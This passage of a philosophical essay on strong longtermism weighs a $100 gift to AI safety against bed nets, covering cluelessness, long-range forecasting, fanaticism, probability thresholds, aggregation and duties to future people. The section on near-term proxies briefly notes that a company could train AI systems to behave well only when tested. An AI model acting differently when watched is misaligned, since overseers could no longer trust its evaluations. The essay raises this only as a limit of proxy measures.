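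In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that the donor should instead use a range of expected values, one for each plausible way of filling in the missing detail. If AI safety has the higher expected value under some of these and the lower under others, an impartial altruist has no justification for preferring either option. DiGiovanni points out that people facing ordinary uncertainty can say exactly which outcomes they are trading off, but no one can do that for outcomes they haven't conceived of.

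DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown effects cancel out just because they could go either way, since the next discovery would break the symmetry. If a donor learns, for example, that many AI safety researchers later help to build more powerful systems, that is some evidence of other harmful side effects not yet noticed. People also tend to notice the considerations they find interesting, so the ones they think of are a biased sample.

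Richard Ngo has objected that people face the same difficulty in ordinary life. People can't list everything that might follow from taking a new job, yet few would say they have no reason to take it. DiGiovanni replies that people can trust such judgements when they understand what drives the results and have often succeeded in similar situations. Neither is true of an act's total effects on the universe. Effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether a project was good.

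This is a sensible place to draw the line, but which side a particular project falls on is a matter of judgement. The route from asteroid detection to a lower risk of extinction is short and well understood. Any remaining doubt about whether an asteroid survey did good must be about whether human survival is good, or about side effects such as the use of deflection technology as a weapon. With AI safety work, there are also many uncertain steps between the work and any reduction in the risk of extinction.

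### How far ahead forecasts hold up

Past forecasts might show how much to trust such judgements. David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt examine this question in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to the chapter, they argue that forecasting decades or centuries ahead is difficult because data are incomplete and dynamics are nonlinear, which means an effect can be far out of proportion to its cause.

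In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, the economists Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West tested whether six simple statistical models make well-calibrated economic forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated if a range with a stated 90% chance of containing the result does contain it about 90% of the time. Lunsford and West compared the forecasts the models would have made with what happened next, using long annual records of ten economic variables in up to 18 countries, 136 series in all.

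Very simple models did reasonably well at 10 and 25 years. For variables that tend to return to an average, one of the successful models assumed that each year's departure from the average partly carries over to the next. For variables that wander without returning, it was enough to use the present value as the best guess for the future. The blogger himaginary (2026) quotes the paper's conclusion that good calibration is possible "for horizons of up to 25 but not 50 years".

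Longtermists define the far future as starting 100 years from now, so 25 years is only a quarter of the way there. Calibration is also a modest standard, because a forecast can meet it by giving a very wide range. In a model where a variable wanders at random, the range grows with the square root of time, so it is twice as wide at 100 years as at 25, and 20 times as wide at 10,000 years. A donor also needs to know how one donation will change a variable, which is harder to forecast than the variable itself.

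Evidence about human forecasters is no more helpful. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasts of ten years or more for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and found little to learn from them. In most cases he could not compare the forecasts with those of a simple method, so it was hard to tell whether they had been difficult to get right. Forecasters often had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate, and few studies could show what made some forecasts better than others. These forecasts therefore don't show whether careful people can predict the far future.

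Gregory Lewis has argued that judgements about which act is better need only be slightly better than chance. Such judgements would be enough to decide the example above, where 50.0125% was sufficient. But they are useful only if we know that they tend to be right rather than wrong. DiGiovanni accepts that success in near-term forecasting is weak evidence that they do, but says that it has to be weighed against the reasons to expect them to be systematically wrong, and that there is no clear way to do so.

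### What a clueless donor can do

The donor could aim at a near-term proxy, something measurable within a few years that tends to go with a better far future. Amanda Askell and Sven Neth discuss this kind of approach in their chapter "Longtermist Myopia", in the volume edited by Greaves and colleagues. A proxy gives the donor feedback in time to correct mistakes. For AI safety, the proxy might be how often systems disobey instructions in tests.

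Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximising a proxy does harm. Test scores reflect only part of what matters in education, so a school that cared only about scores could neglect the rest. An AI company could likewise train its systems to behave well only when someone is testing them. A donor who uses a proxy also still needs some reason to think that a better score now means a better world in a thousand years.

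Another response is to keep options open by preventing extinction and other irreversible changes, so that later, better-informed people can decide. A medieval donor who had paid for schools and libraries would probably look wiser today than one who had paid for forced conversions. The same reasoning supports funding research or saving money for later use. But all of these strategies rely on later people using their knowledge and resources well. Someone who can't tell whether a long human future would be good on balance also can't tell whether it would be good to make future people more capable.

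Thornley has shown that a donor with imprecise credences can still rule out some options. His essay won a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, which drew 76 entries in August 2026. Suppose that a campaign to slow AI development does well exactly where AI safety research does badly:

| Use of $100 | Lives saved, first function | Lives saved, second function |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | 20 | −10 |
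| Campaign to slow AI | −10 | 20 |
| Coin toss between the two | 5 | 5 |
| Bed nets, direct effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Neither of the first two options beats nets on both functions, but tossing a coin to choose between them does. An impartial altruist would therefore have a reason to prefer the coin toss to nets, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion that no such preference is ever justified.

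Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted both that people could identify such options in practice and that the donor must prefer to randomise. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Clifton also thought being best on one function is weak support for an option that looks terrible on another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that the maximality rule lets a single outlying function overturn a preference that all the others support. He suggested measuring how strongly the whole range favours one option. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the example, AI safety's range runs from −10 to 20 lives, with a midpoint of 5 and a half-width of 15, so AI safety is favoured over nets with a score of about 0.33. A score above 1 would mean that the ranges don't overlap. Clifton found the idea interesting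 but thought the edges of any real donor's range would be too vague to give a usable score. The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds.

The donor could also set aside the effects they are clueless about and act on the rest, which philosophers call bracketing. On one version, the donor asks which option is better for each person and counts only the clear answers. A child who would otherwise die of malaria clearly benefits from a net, but the donor may have no more reason to expect a benefit than a harm for someone born in 3000. This version would favour nets, and it fits the idea that altruism is concern for particular people.

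However, the result depends on how the donor describes those people. Mogensen points out that if we invent a name for whoever would have a particular level of welfare under one option, it can be certain that the other option would be worse for the person with that name. DiGiovanni expects that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation will be good for some far-future people and bad for others, so even this approach may leave the donor unable to decide.

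DiGiovanni's argument applies to impartial concern for all consequences. It does not undermine compassion, honesty or other values, and DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters. A donor moved by compassion for children at risk of malaria could still buy nets without claiming that this would have the best consequences overall.

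## Deciding how much a tiny probability should count

Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, 1,000 times as many as the safe option. But it will almost certainly save nobody, and the 1,000 people the donor could have saved will die. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, accept that intuitively it is permissible to save the 1,000.

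Fanaticism means preferring a chance of an enormous good, however tiny the chance, to the certainty of a smaller but still large good. Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, because a large enough good makes up for any probability above zero. In the test case, $100 for AI safety has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, the same odds as the gamble. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

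The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days if you hand over your wallet. If losing the wallet would be as bad for you as losing one happy day, you maximise expected value by handing it over as long as you think the stranger has more than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of keeping the promise. If you think the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more days. Finding bigger promises less credible protects you only if your probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows.

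### A series of good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why it is hard to maintain that expected value stops working when probabilities are very small. They imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

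| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. The same problem arises if the prizes are lives saved rather than extra years of life.

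There are only three possible responses. The first is to accept every trade, which is fanaticism. The second is to refuse some trade no matter how much larger the prize becomes, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. On that view, someone could improve their position 50,000 times in a row and end up no better off.

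### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives are worse. One of his cases is close to the test case. A donor can spend $2,000 on nets that are certain to save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should buy the nets, but doesn't trust it. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings show that people handle small probabilities badly, but not that they would change their minds about a one-in-a-trillion gamble if they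 understood it perfectly.

In his main arguments, Wilkinson tries to show what else someone must accept if they reject fanaticism. Suppose a donor would give up one certain life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving enough people, but would not give up 1,000 certain lives for that chance, however many people it might save. Multiplying the numbers of lives in the first choice by 1,000 produces a choice of the second kind. The donor's preference therefore changes with scale, which is strange if the thousandth life matters as much as the first.

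The donor could avoid this by refusing to give up any certain benefit, however small, for the one-in-a-trillion chance. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as you like, where the lower chance of saving people, however many it would save, is no better than the higher chance of a trivial benefit.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity also makes choices depend on irrelevant events. Suppose a timid donor refuses to swap a 10.001% chance of saving 1,000 people for a 10% chance of saving a trillion. Suppose also that an event in a distant galaxy has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people there, whatever the donor does. The donor can either save nearly a trillion people here if that event happens, or save 1,000 people here in a separate event that has a 0.001% chance. The first option seems far better. But across the whole universe,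 the two options offer the same chances as the trade the donor refused, so the donor must refuse the first option too.

Wilkinson adds an argument based on our ignorance of how well most people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that this uncertainty may force someone who rejects fanaticism to call a gamble better, even though they know further research would change their mind, whatever it found. They can avoid this only by letting settled facts about ancient history affect which of today's options is better.

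### Whether these arguments work

Russell (2021) finds in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principles behind the last two arguments conflict with fanaticism. The galaxy argument relies on the principle that events we can't affect make no difference to which option is better. Russell tests this principle with a lottery in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The lottery saves two people if heads comes on the first flip, four if it comes on the second, eight if it comes on the third, and so on. Two worse lotteries have the same odds but always save one person fewer, so they save one, three, seven and so on.

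If distant events don't matter, then running the better lottery both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than running an inferior lottery in each place. But one extra coin can link the two inferior lotteries. If the coin lands heads, the first saves one person and the second saves one fewer than twice the number the better lottery saves. If it lands tails, these numbers are swapped. Together, the inferior lotteries then always save as many people as two copies of the better one, so neither arrangement can be better if only the number saved matters.

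The Indus Valley argument relies on the principle that an option can't be better now if it would not be better whatever you learned next. Fanatics break this principle too. The coin lottery has an infinite expected value, since each possible result adds one life to the total, so a fanatic prefers it to any number of lives it could actually save. Suppose there is a second, independent lottery that is the same except that it saves one extra person whatever the result. The second lottery is better, but whatever its result turns out to be, a fanatic who learns it would rather have the first.

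Weaker versions of both principles do support fanaticism. For example, the galaxy argument still works if the principle about distant events applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell doubts that there is a good reason to accept this limited version but not the general one, and does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. This seems right, because the two arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has strange consequences, but accepting it has similar ones.

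If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good beats any certain good, as fanaticism holds, then the same chance of an infinite good must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas call the resulting attitude infinity obsession. A fanatical donor who can't rule out an infinite future would have to choose between nets and AI safety by which makes such a future more likely, and the 10¹⁴ lives of the restricted estimate would hardly matter.

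### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest alternative is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. Monton argues that people live only once, so they can't expect rare wins to make up for their many losses. Wilkinson finds this somewhat persuasive for choices about people's own lives. But many people make decisions that affect the world, and if they take enough gambles, some will succeed. That reply is weaker when the gambles are donations to prevent extinction, because they all affect the same outcome.

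We can easily defeat a probability threshold by splitting one risk into many. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. By specifying details such as which system causes the catastrophe and at what minute, we could list a million equally likely versions, each with a probability of one in a billion. Each version is below the threshold, so we would ignore them all, even though together they make up a 1 in 1,000 risk.

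Beckstead and Thomas try to repair the rule with what they call tail discounting. It ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in a million, it ignores the very worst outcomes only if their combined probability is less than one in a million, and treats the very best the same way. Splitting a risk no longer makes it disappear, because tail discounting adds the probabilities of the pieces together.

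Tail discounting still has strange implications near the threshold. A chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a minutely larger chance, just above it, of saving one life. The rule also permits gambles that look almost as fanatical as the ones it rules out. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of saving a large enough number of people is still better than saving any given number for certain.

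Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise rule for ignoring tiny probabilities leads either to fanatical choices or to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore improbable possibilities also stop caring about differences between them. Someone who ignores every risk below one in a million has no reason to cut a risk from one in two million to one in a billion, or to care whether it threatens one person or everybody.

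Even a workable threshold might not favour nets. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. In the test case, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, far above a threshold of one in a million. The restricted estimate doesn't rely on any improbable future, and the main estimate needs only a 0.1% chance of settling the Solar System, which is also above the threshold. The threshold would exclude the low estimate if it came from a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System.

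A $100 donation lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to very slightly less than 0.1%. This reduction is below the threshold, but all of it still counts under a rule for ignoring improbable outcomes, because the probability of the catastrophe is above the threshold with or without the donation.

To exclude the donation, the donor would have to ignore small changes in probability instead of small probabilities. But a group that follows this rule can reach a result that all its members reject. If ten million donors each ignore a one-in-a-trillion reduction, together they give up a reduction of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the threshold.

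### Limits on value and aversion to risk

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. In the test case, the donor should then choose nets if the value of additional lives levels off before it reaches the break-even point of 25 billion lives.

But once the world is close to the limit, even large improvements hardly count. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring someone very close to it. One gamble gives that person 10¹⁰ happy years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra second of misery can matter more than all the extra happy years, so the first gamble is better.

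A limit doesn't remove every long shot either. Suppose historians in a utopia can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that its past was terrible. If the theory is false, the world is already about as good as it can be, so a benefit for everyone alive would add almost nothing. It might therefore be better to choose a benefit that would help only a few people, and only in the unlikely event that the theory is true. A limit could also undermine the case for nets, since saving a child would add very little if enough people had already lived well elsewhere.

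Gambles can also have terrible outcomes. Unless there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, we would have to give up a great deal to prevent a tiny chance of enormous suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit especially hard to believe, because further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

Even with ordinary risk aversion, a large enough payoff can outweigh a tiny probability. Suppose an outcome's score is the square root of the number of lives saved, so that each extra life adds less than the one before. Saving 1,000 people for certain then scores about 32, while the one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion has an expected score of 0.001. But the gamble would score higher if it could save more than 10²⁷ people. Only a score with a ceiling would prevent this, and a ceiling brings back the problems with limits.

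The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that represents risk aversion by adjusting the probabilities instead. If the adjustment squares the chance of winning, a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as 1 in 10²⁴. The gamble still ranks above the alternative once the prize exceeds 10²⁷ lives.

Risk aversion may even favour AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the far-future projects they recommend reduce the risk of catastrophe, and risk-averse people will usually give up more to avoid the worst outcomes. This assumes that donors care about risks to the world. A donor who mainly wants to avoid spending money that achieves nothing would still prefer bed nets.

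### The individual's chance and society's chance

Greaves and MacAskill respond to the charge of fanaticism by arguing that the probabilities are not extremely small for society as a whole. The 1 in 100,000 reduction they expect from spending $1 billion is about ten times the risk of dying while cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt to reduce that smaller risk.

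The probabilities are much smaller for individual donors. If the effect is proportional, a $10,000 gift lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. (The 2021 paper gives the total as $10 billion here, but its result follows only from $1 billion.) Wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about 1 in a billion. A donor would have to give $100,000 to reduce the chance of catastrophe by that much, and a $100 gift would reduce it by only a thousandth as much. Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that people wear seat belts on short trips to avoid such a small risk.

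Voting is a closer comparison, because one person's choice contributes to a result that affects millions. Suppose a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national election. Many people would still think voting worth an hour of their time, even though their vote will almost certainly not change the result. The chance of deciding the election is 100,000 times as large as the chance that $100 prevents extinction, although far more may be at stake in that case.

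There is a good reason to consider the total effect of many gifts. If spending $1 billion on AI safety is worthwhile, and each $100 does an equal share of the good, it is odd to call each of the ten million gifts a mistake. However, a donor controls only one gift. Whether the other donors give doesn't depend on what this donor does, so the difference made by the $100 is still one in a trillion.

The total still helps distinguish AI safety from Pascal's mugging. Suppose each mugger's promise has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being true. If eight billion people each paid a different mugger, the chance that even one promise was true would still be less than 1 in 10²⁰. Many small donations to AI safety, by contrast, add up to a probability that people take seriously in everyday life.

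The one-in-a-trillion figure also depends on a cautious estimate of 0.1% for the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the risk were 10%, each $100 would lower it by 1 in 10 billion. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not undermine their case, because they trust intuitions about what society should do more than intuitions about very small probabilities.

Ten million donors are more likely than one to prevent a catastrophe, but they do not make it more likely that humanity will then settle the galaxy. Tarsney found that the case for longtermism sometimes depends on such improbable futures. A donor who rejects fanaticism could still support spending $1 billion on AI safety because humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving on Earth for a million years, but should not support it only because of a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will settle the Solar System.

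## Moving from what is best to what one ought to do

Even if AI safety is the better use of $100, the donor may have no duty to choose it. Most people think that some acts, such as torture, are wrong even when they would do more good, and that people may refuse some sacrifices. Philosophers call these prohibitions side-constraints and these permissions personal prerogatives. Someone who believes in them can accept axiological strong longtermism and reject the deontic version.

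### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill try to get from one version to the other without assuming that people must always do the most good they can. Their argument has two premises:

1. One ought to choose an option close to the best whenever the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor.
2. The most important decisions that people face today meet all three conditions.

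If both premises and the axiological version are true, then in those decisions one ought to choose an option that does most of its good in the far future.

The premise about high stakes is fairly modest. Many people object to Kant's view that you should not lie even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. The premise also leaves room for absolute rules, perhaps that parents may always save their own child or that nobody may ever torture.

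In the test case, two of the three conditions clearly hold. The donor has already set the $100 aside, so giving it to AI safety costs them no more than giving it to nets, and neither gift violates anyone's rights. The third condition, that the stakes are very high, depends on the earlier steps. On the restricted estimate, the choice is between 100 lives and 0.025. If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, it is between 0.05 and 0.025, a difference few people would call very high stakes. Greaves and MacAskill claim the condition holds "at least" on their main and low estimates.

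### Many small claims against a few large ones

A case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon challenges the premise about high stakes. In it, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for everyone watching. Many people think we ought to rescue Jones however large the audience is.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that with enough viewers, leaving Jones to suffer would be a better outcome than interrupting a football broadcast to rescue him. It is better to spare many people a slightly milder pain than to spare Jones his, better again to spare a still larger group something milder, and so on down to a spoiled match. If "better than" carries over from step to step, it is better to leave the broadcast on. But "ought to choose" may not carry over in this way, so we can still have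 a duty to rescue Jones. The value at stake grows with the audience, and no side-constraint forbids leaving the broadcast on, so high stakes alone don't seem to create a duty to do what is best.

In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) sorts moral theories by how they weigh many small claims against a large one. Fully aggregative views add up everyone's claims, so enough small claims always outweigh a large one. Non-aggregative views favour the strongest individual claim, however many weaker claims compete with it. Partially aggregative views add claims together only if they are similar enough in strength. On these views, we may save ten people from severe disability instead of one from death, but no number of headaches outweighs a death.

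In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) applies these views to a philanthropist called Arthur. Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

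| | Treat ten patients | Halve 100 million separate risks | Halve one shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved in expectation | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Fall in each person's chance of death | Almost 100% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Most likely result | Ten people live | About 50 people live | No difference |

One way to compare the claims is by each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Each patient's claim is then enormously stronger than anyone else's, so on a non-aggregative view Arthur should treat the patients. The same is true on partially aggregative views if the smaller claims are too weak to count. Curran tests this by imagining that Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road. Harry should cross to help, although there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. If Harry can't put that tiny risk ahead of the child's life, it seems that 100 million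 people can't put their own tiny risks ahead of the patients' lives.

The other way is to look at final outcomes and consider the claims of whoever would die. If each of the 100 million faced a separate risk, Arthur could expect about 100 of them to die without the research and about 50 with it. The research would then save about 50 actual people, whose claims would outweigh those of the ten patients. But a catastrophe would kill all 100 million or nobody, so Arthur can't justify letting the patients die by pointing to 50 others who would probably have died instead. Curran therefore reduces each of the 100 million claims in proportion to the tiny change in probability, which again makes them too weak to compete. On these views, Arthur must treat the patients rather than fund the research.

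We could avoid that verdict by deciding which claims count before discounting them for improbability. But then we could never open a flight path that saves many travellers time if it imposed a tiny risk of death on one islander below.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that such views would excuse people from obvious duties. A voter, or a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, could expect to make only a tiny difference to any particular person. Yet people have a duty to act in at least some cases like these, and the most natural explanation is how much is at stake overall. They concede in a footnote, crediting an anonymous referee, that this reply is weakened because voters and soldiers are not passing up a chance to save many identified people, as Arthur would be.

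That weakness matters less in the test case, because nobody can say in advance which child a net will save. Suppose $100 buys nets for 20 children and reduces each child's risk of death by about 1 in 800. That is still over a billion times the one-in-a-trillion reduction from AI safety, so the comparison of prospects favours nets. Final outcomes favour them too, since many such gifts will predictably save real children.

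However, a view that always satisfies the strongest individual claim would also choose a certain rescue over nets, almost whatever the rescue cost. It would have us spend $1 million curing one patient instead of buying nets that would save 250 children. Mogensen makes a similar objection about vaccinating a whole population, and concludes that aggregation is not the main issue for longtermism. Heikkinen disagrees and thinks longtermists need to argue against anti-aggregative views rather than accommodate them.

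Partially aggregative views may allow the nets, since many people think nobody has to take a 1 in 800 risk of death to rescue a stranger. But these views still have trouble with shared risks. Curran accepts that they would probably rule out many present-day precautions against natural disasters when the money could save identified people instead. He suspects that no theory can both require us to rescue people like Jones and allow us to prepare for catastrophes.

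### Duties to people who might never exist

Curran assumes that future people have claims like anyone else's. Mogensen thinks the central difficulty is the non-identity problem. In his version, a woman called Hiroko will have a blind child if she conceives now and a different, sighted child if she waits a year. He assumes that blindness lowers welfare and accepts that waiting would be better, but doubts that Hiroko has a duty to wait.

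She could permissibly have a blind child if the only alternative were no child, and she could permissibly remain childless if the only alternative were a sighted child. Mogensen asks why having the blind child should become wrong just because she could have a sighted one instead. The explanation can't simply be that waiting requires little sacrifice, because we can suppose that remaining childless would require none. Mogensen thinks this puts the burden of proof on anyone who says she may not conceive now, though it doesn't prove that she may.

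Raising the stakes doesn't seem to change the answer. If Hiroko faced the same choice again and again, she could presumably choose the same way each time, even though the total loss of welfare would grow without limit.

To explain this, Mogensen distinguishes between reasons that justify an act and reasons that require it. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a life at great personal risk. You may also stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk. But you may not break the promise just to play video games. Saving the life is a strong enough reason to justify breaking the promise, but it does not require you to take the risk. Mogensen suggests that the value of creating a happy life might similarly justify acts but never require them. The misery of a life not worth living could still require us to prevent it.

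On this view, the donor may give to AI safety for the sake of future happy people but has no duty to them to do so. People alive now still have claims, but $100 given to AI safety saves only 0.008 lives among them, compared with 0.025 for nets. The case for a duty would be stronger if the money prevented a future full of suffering.

Greaves and MacAskill object that this kind of reasoning would also undermine the duty to fight climate change. Nearly all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born. Yet it is hard to believe that governments have no duty to protect future people. Mogensen's view could explain part of that duty, because climate policy also protects people already alive and prevents miserable lives, but it probably can't explain all of it. The climate example therefore gives good reason to think we have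 some duties to people whose identities we affect, but it doesn't show that these duties grow in proportion to the number of people.

### Whether helping enough is enough

Charlotte Unruh rejects the duty more directly in "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Unruh holds that people have a duty to help others often enough, but may choose whom to help and how. They have no general duty to do whatever would help most, even when the sacrifice would be small. On this view, a donor who regularly supports malaria charities has fulfilled the duty to help. "In defense of stakes sensitivity", a critical reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the chapter at length.

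The forum post objects that this allows too much. Suppose someone's finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. It would be indecent not to press it, even if their chosen cause is music. If a second button supported the arts and only one of the two could work, some people might think it permissible to choose the arts. But if the first button prevented a genocide, choosing the arts would again be indecent.

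The lifeguard example is convincing, but a donor who chooses nets isn't leaving anyone to drown for no reason. The genocide example is closer to the test case, though pressing that button is certain to work. The post also argues that good people want to know what they have most reason to do, not just the minimum duty requires. That may well be right, and longtermism would still matter to a conscientious donor. But it weakens the conclusion, because someone who chose nets might be making a mistake without doing anything wrong.

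A duty not to cause harm might avoid some of these objections. Floris (2026) notes that philosophers have mainly discussed longtermism as an undirected duty to do good, one owed to no one in particular. But *Longtermism*, another forum essay, credits Unruh with the point that causing harm is intuitively worse than failing to produce a benefit. Someone who builds a dangerous technology may therefore have a stricter duty to future people than a donor who could pay to make it safer.

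### How much a donor or a society must give

So far the donor has only had to decide where $100 should go. If high stakes create duties, the donor must also ask whether they ought to give more.

In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that philosophers have underestimated this problem because they usually think about what rich people owe poor people alive today. Elizabeth Ashford, for example, argued that utilitarianism demands so much because extreme poverty is a permanent emergency. Mogensen replies that utilitarianism would demand a great deal even if everyone in each generation were equally well off.

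His example is a simple economy like the one behind Arrow's objection to zero discounting. The best share of income to save is (*r* − *δ*)/*ηr*, where *δ* is now only the yearly chance of extinction. If the return *r* is 4%, the chance of extinction is 0.1% and *η* is 1, the best share is 97.5%. A more realistic model by the economist James Mirrlees still gave savings rates of up to 50%.

Raising *η* lowers these figures, but it increases what rich people owe to poor people today. With *η* at 2, someone who consumes $36,000 a year would have to give up to half of that to prevent a 1% loss for someone who consumes $360.

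The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed letting people count their own interests more heavily than other people's. Suppose that spending $100 on yourself is worth one good day, or about 1/30,000 of a life. You could refuse to spend it on bed nets if you counted your own welfare more than 750 times as heavily as a stranger's. To refuse to spend it on AI safety, you would need a weight of 3 million on the restricted estimate, and 3 × 10¹⁶ on the main one.

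Mogensen points out that weights this large would let people refuse far too much. At a weight of 3 million, you would have no duty to accept even a 1 in 3 million risk of death to save a stranger. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of death from driving at one in a million for every 500 miles, so at this weight you could refuse a 200-mile drive that would save someone's life. At the larger weight, you could refuse a 150-mile drive that would save everyone alive.

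A limit on the total sacrifice seems more plausible. Greaves and MacAskill don't say where the limit should be, but they think society and most people in rich countries are far below it. This is easiest to accept for society. If the world spends about 0.001% of its output on reducing existential risk, as Greaves and Tarsney assume, a limit of 1% would still allow a thousandfold increase. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* likewise bases the duty on large benefits and comparatively small personal sacrifices. For an individual, a limit on how much to give doesn't determine where to give it, so the donor still has to choose between bed nets and AI safety.

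### Harm and neglect

Critics such as the philosopher Émile Torres argue that people who believe in an enormous future could use it to excuse terrible acts today. If a massacre slightly reduced the risk of extinction, the expected benefit might seem to outweigh the deaths. Greaves and MacAskill give two reasons to deny that the long-term benefits of the French Revolution could justify the guillotine. First, constraints against such serious harm may be absolute, or nearly so. Second, there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good, as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

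The stakes-sensitivity argument doesn't justify atrocities, because it applies only when no serious side-constraint is involved. But many philosophers who accept side-constraints think that enough good can override them. If saving a million lives would justify killing one innocent person, then on the main estimate, benefits to the far future could easily justify it too. To avoid this conclusion, these philosophers must either treat the constraint as absolute or find a reason not to count speculative future lives towards the million. The point about alternatives is sensible, but it depends on the facts of each case, which people who believe they are saving the world may judge poorly.

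Strong longtermism recommends a kind of neglect. If saving a life with bed nets costs $4,000, and forty donors each move $100 from nets to AI safety, one child who would have lived will probably die. Masrani's *Against longtermism* warns that people could use the same reasoning against funding any charitable cause by "fiddling with the numbers". Mogensen cites an even more uncomfortable suggestion by the economist Tyler Cowen that, because rich people earn higher returns on their wealth, a utilitarian who cares about long-run growth might have to explain why money should not go from the poor to the rich.

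Greaves and MacAskill can answer that every choice between charities leaves someone without help, and that failing to help is different from violating someone's rights. This is true but unlikely to satisfy a critic who thinks people alive now have a special claim to help. The neglect would also be limited if longtermists asked only for a small share of world output, as in the minimal version.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded longtermist projects, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding customers and investors. The stakes-sensitivity argument doesn't support fraud, because fraud violates a serious side-constraint. His case is still a reason to worry about how people behave when they believe that a great deal depends on their having more money. But it doesn't show that longtermism is false, just as Ord's modest request for 0.1% of GDP doesn't show that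 strong longtermism is undemanding.

### Who gets to decide

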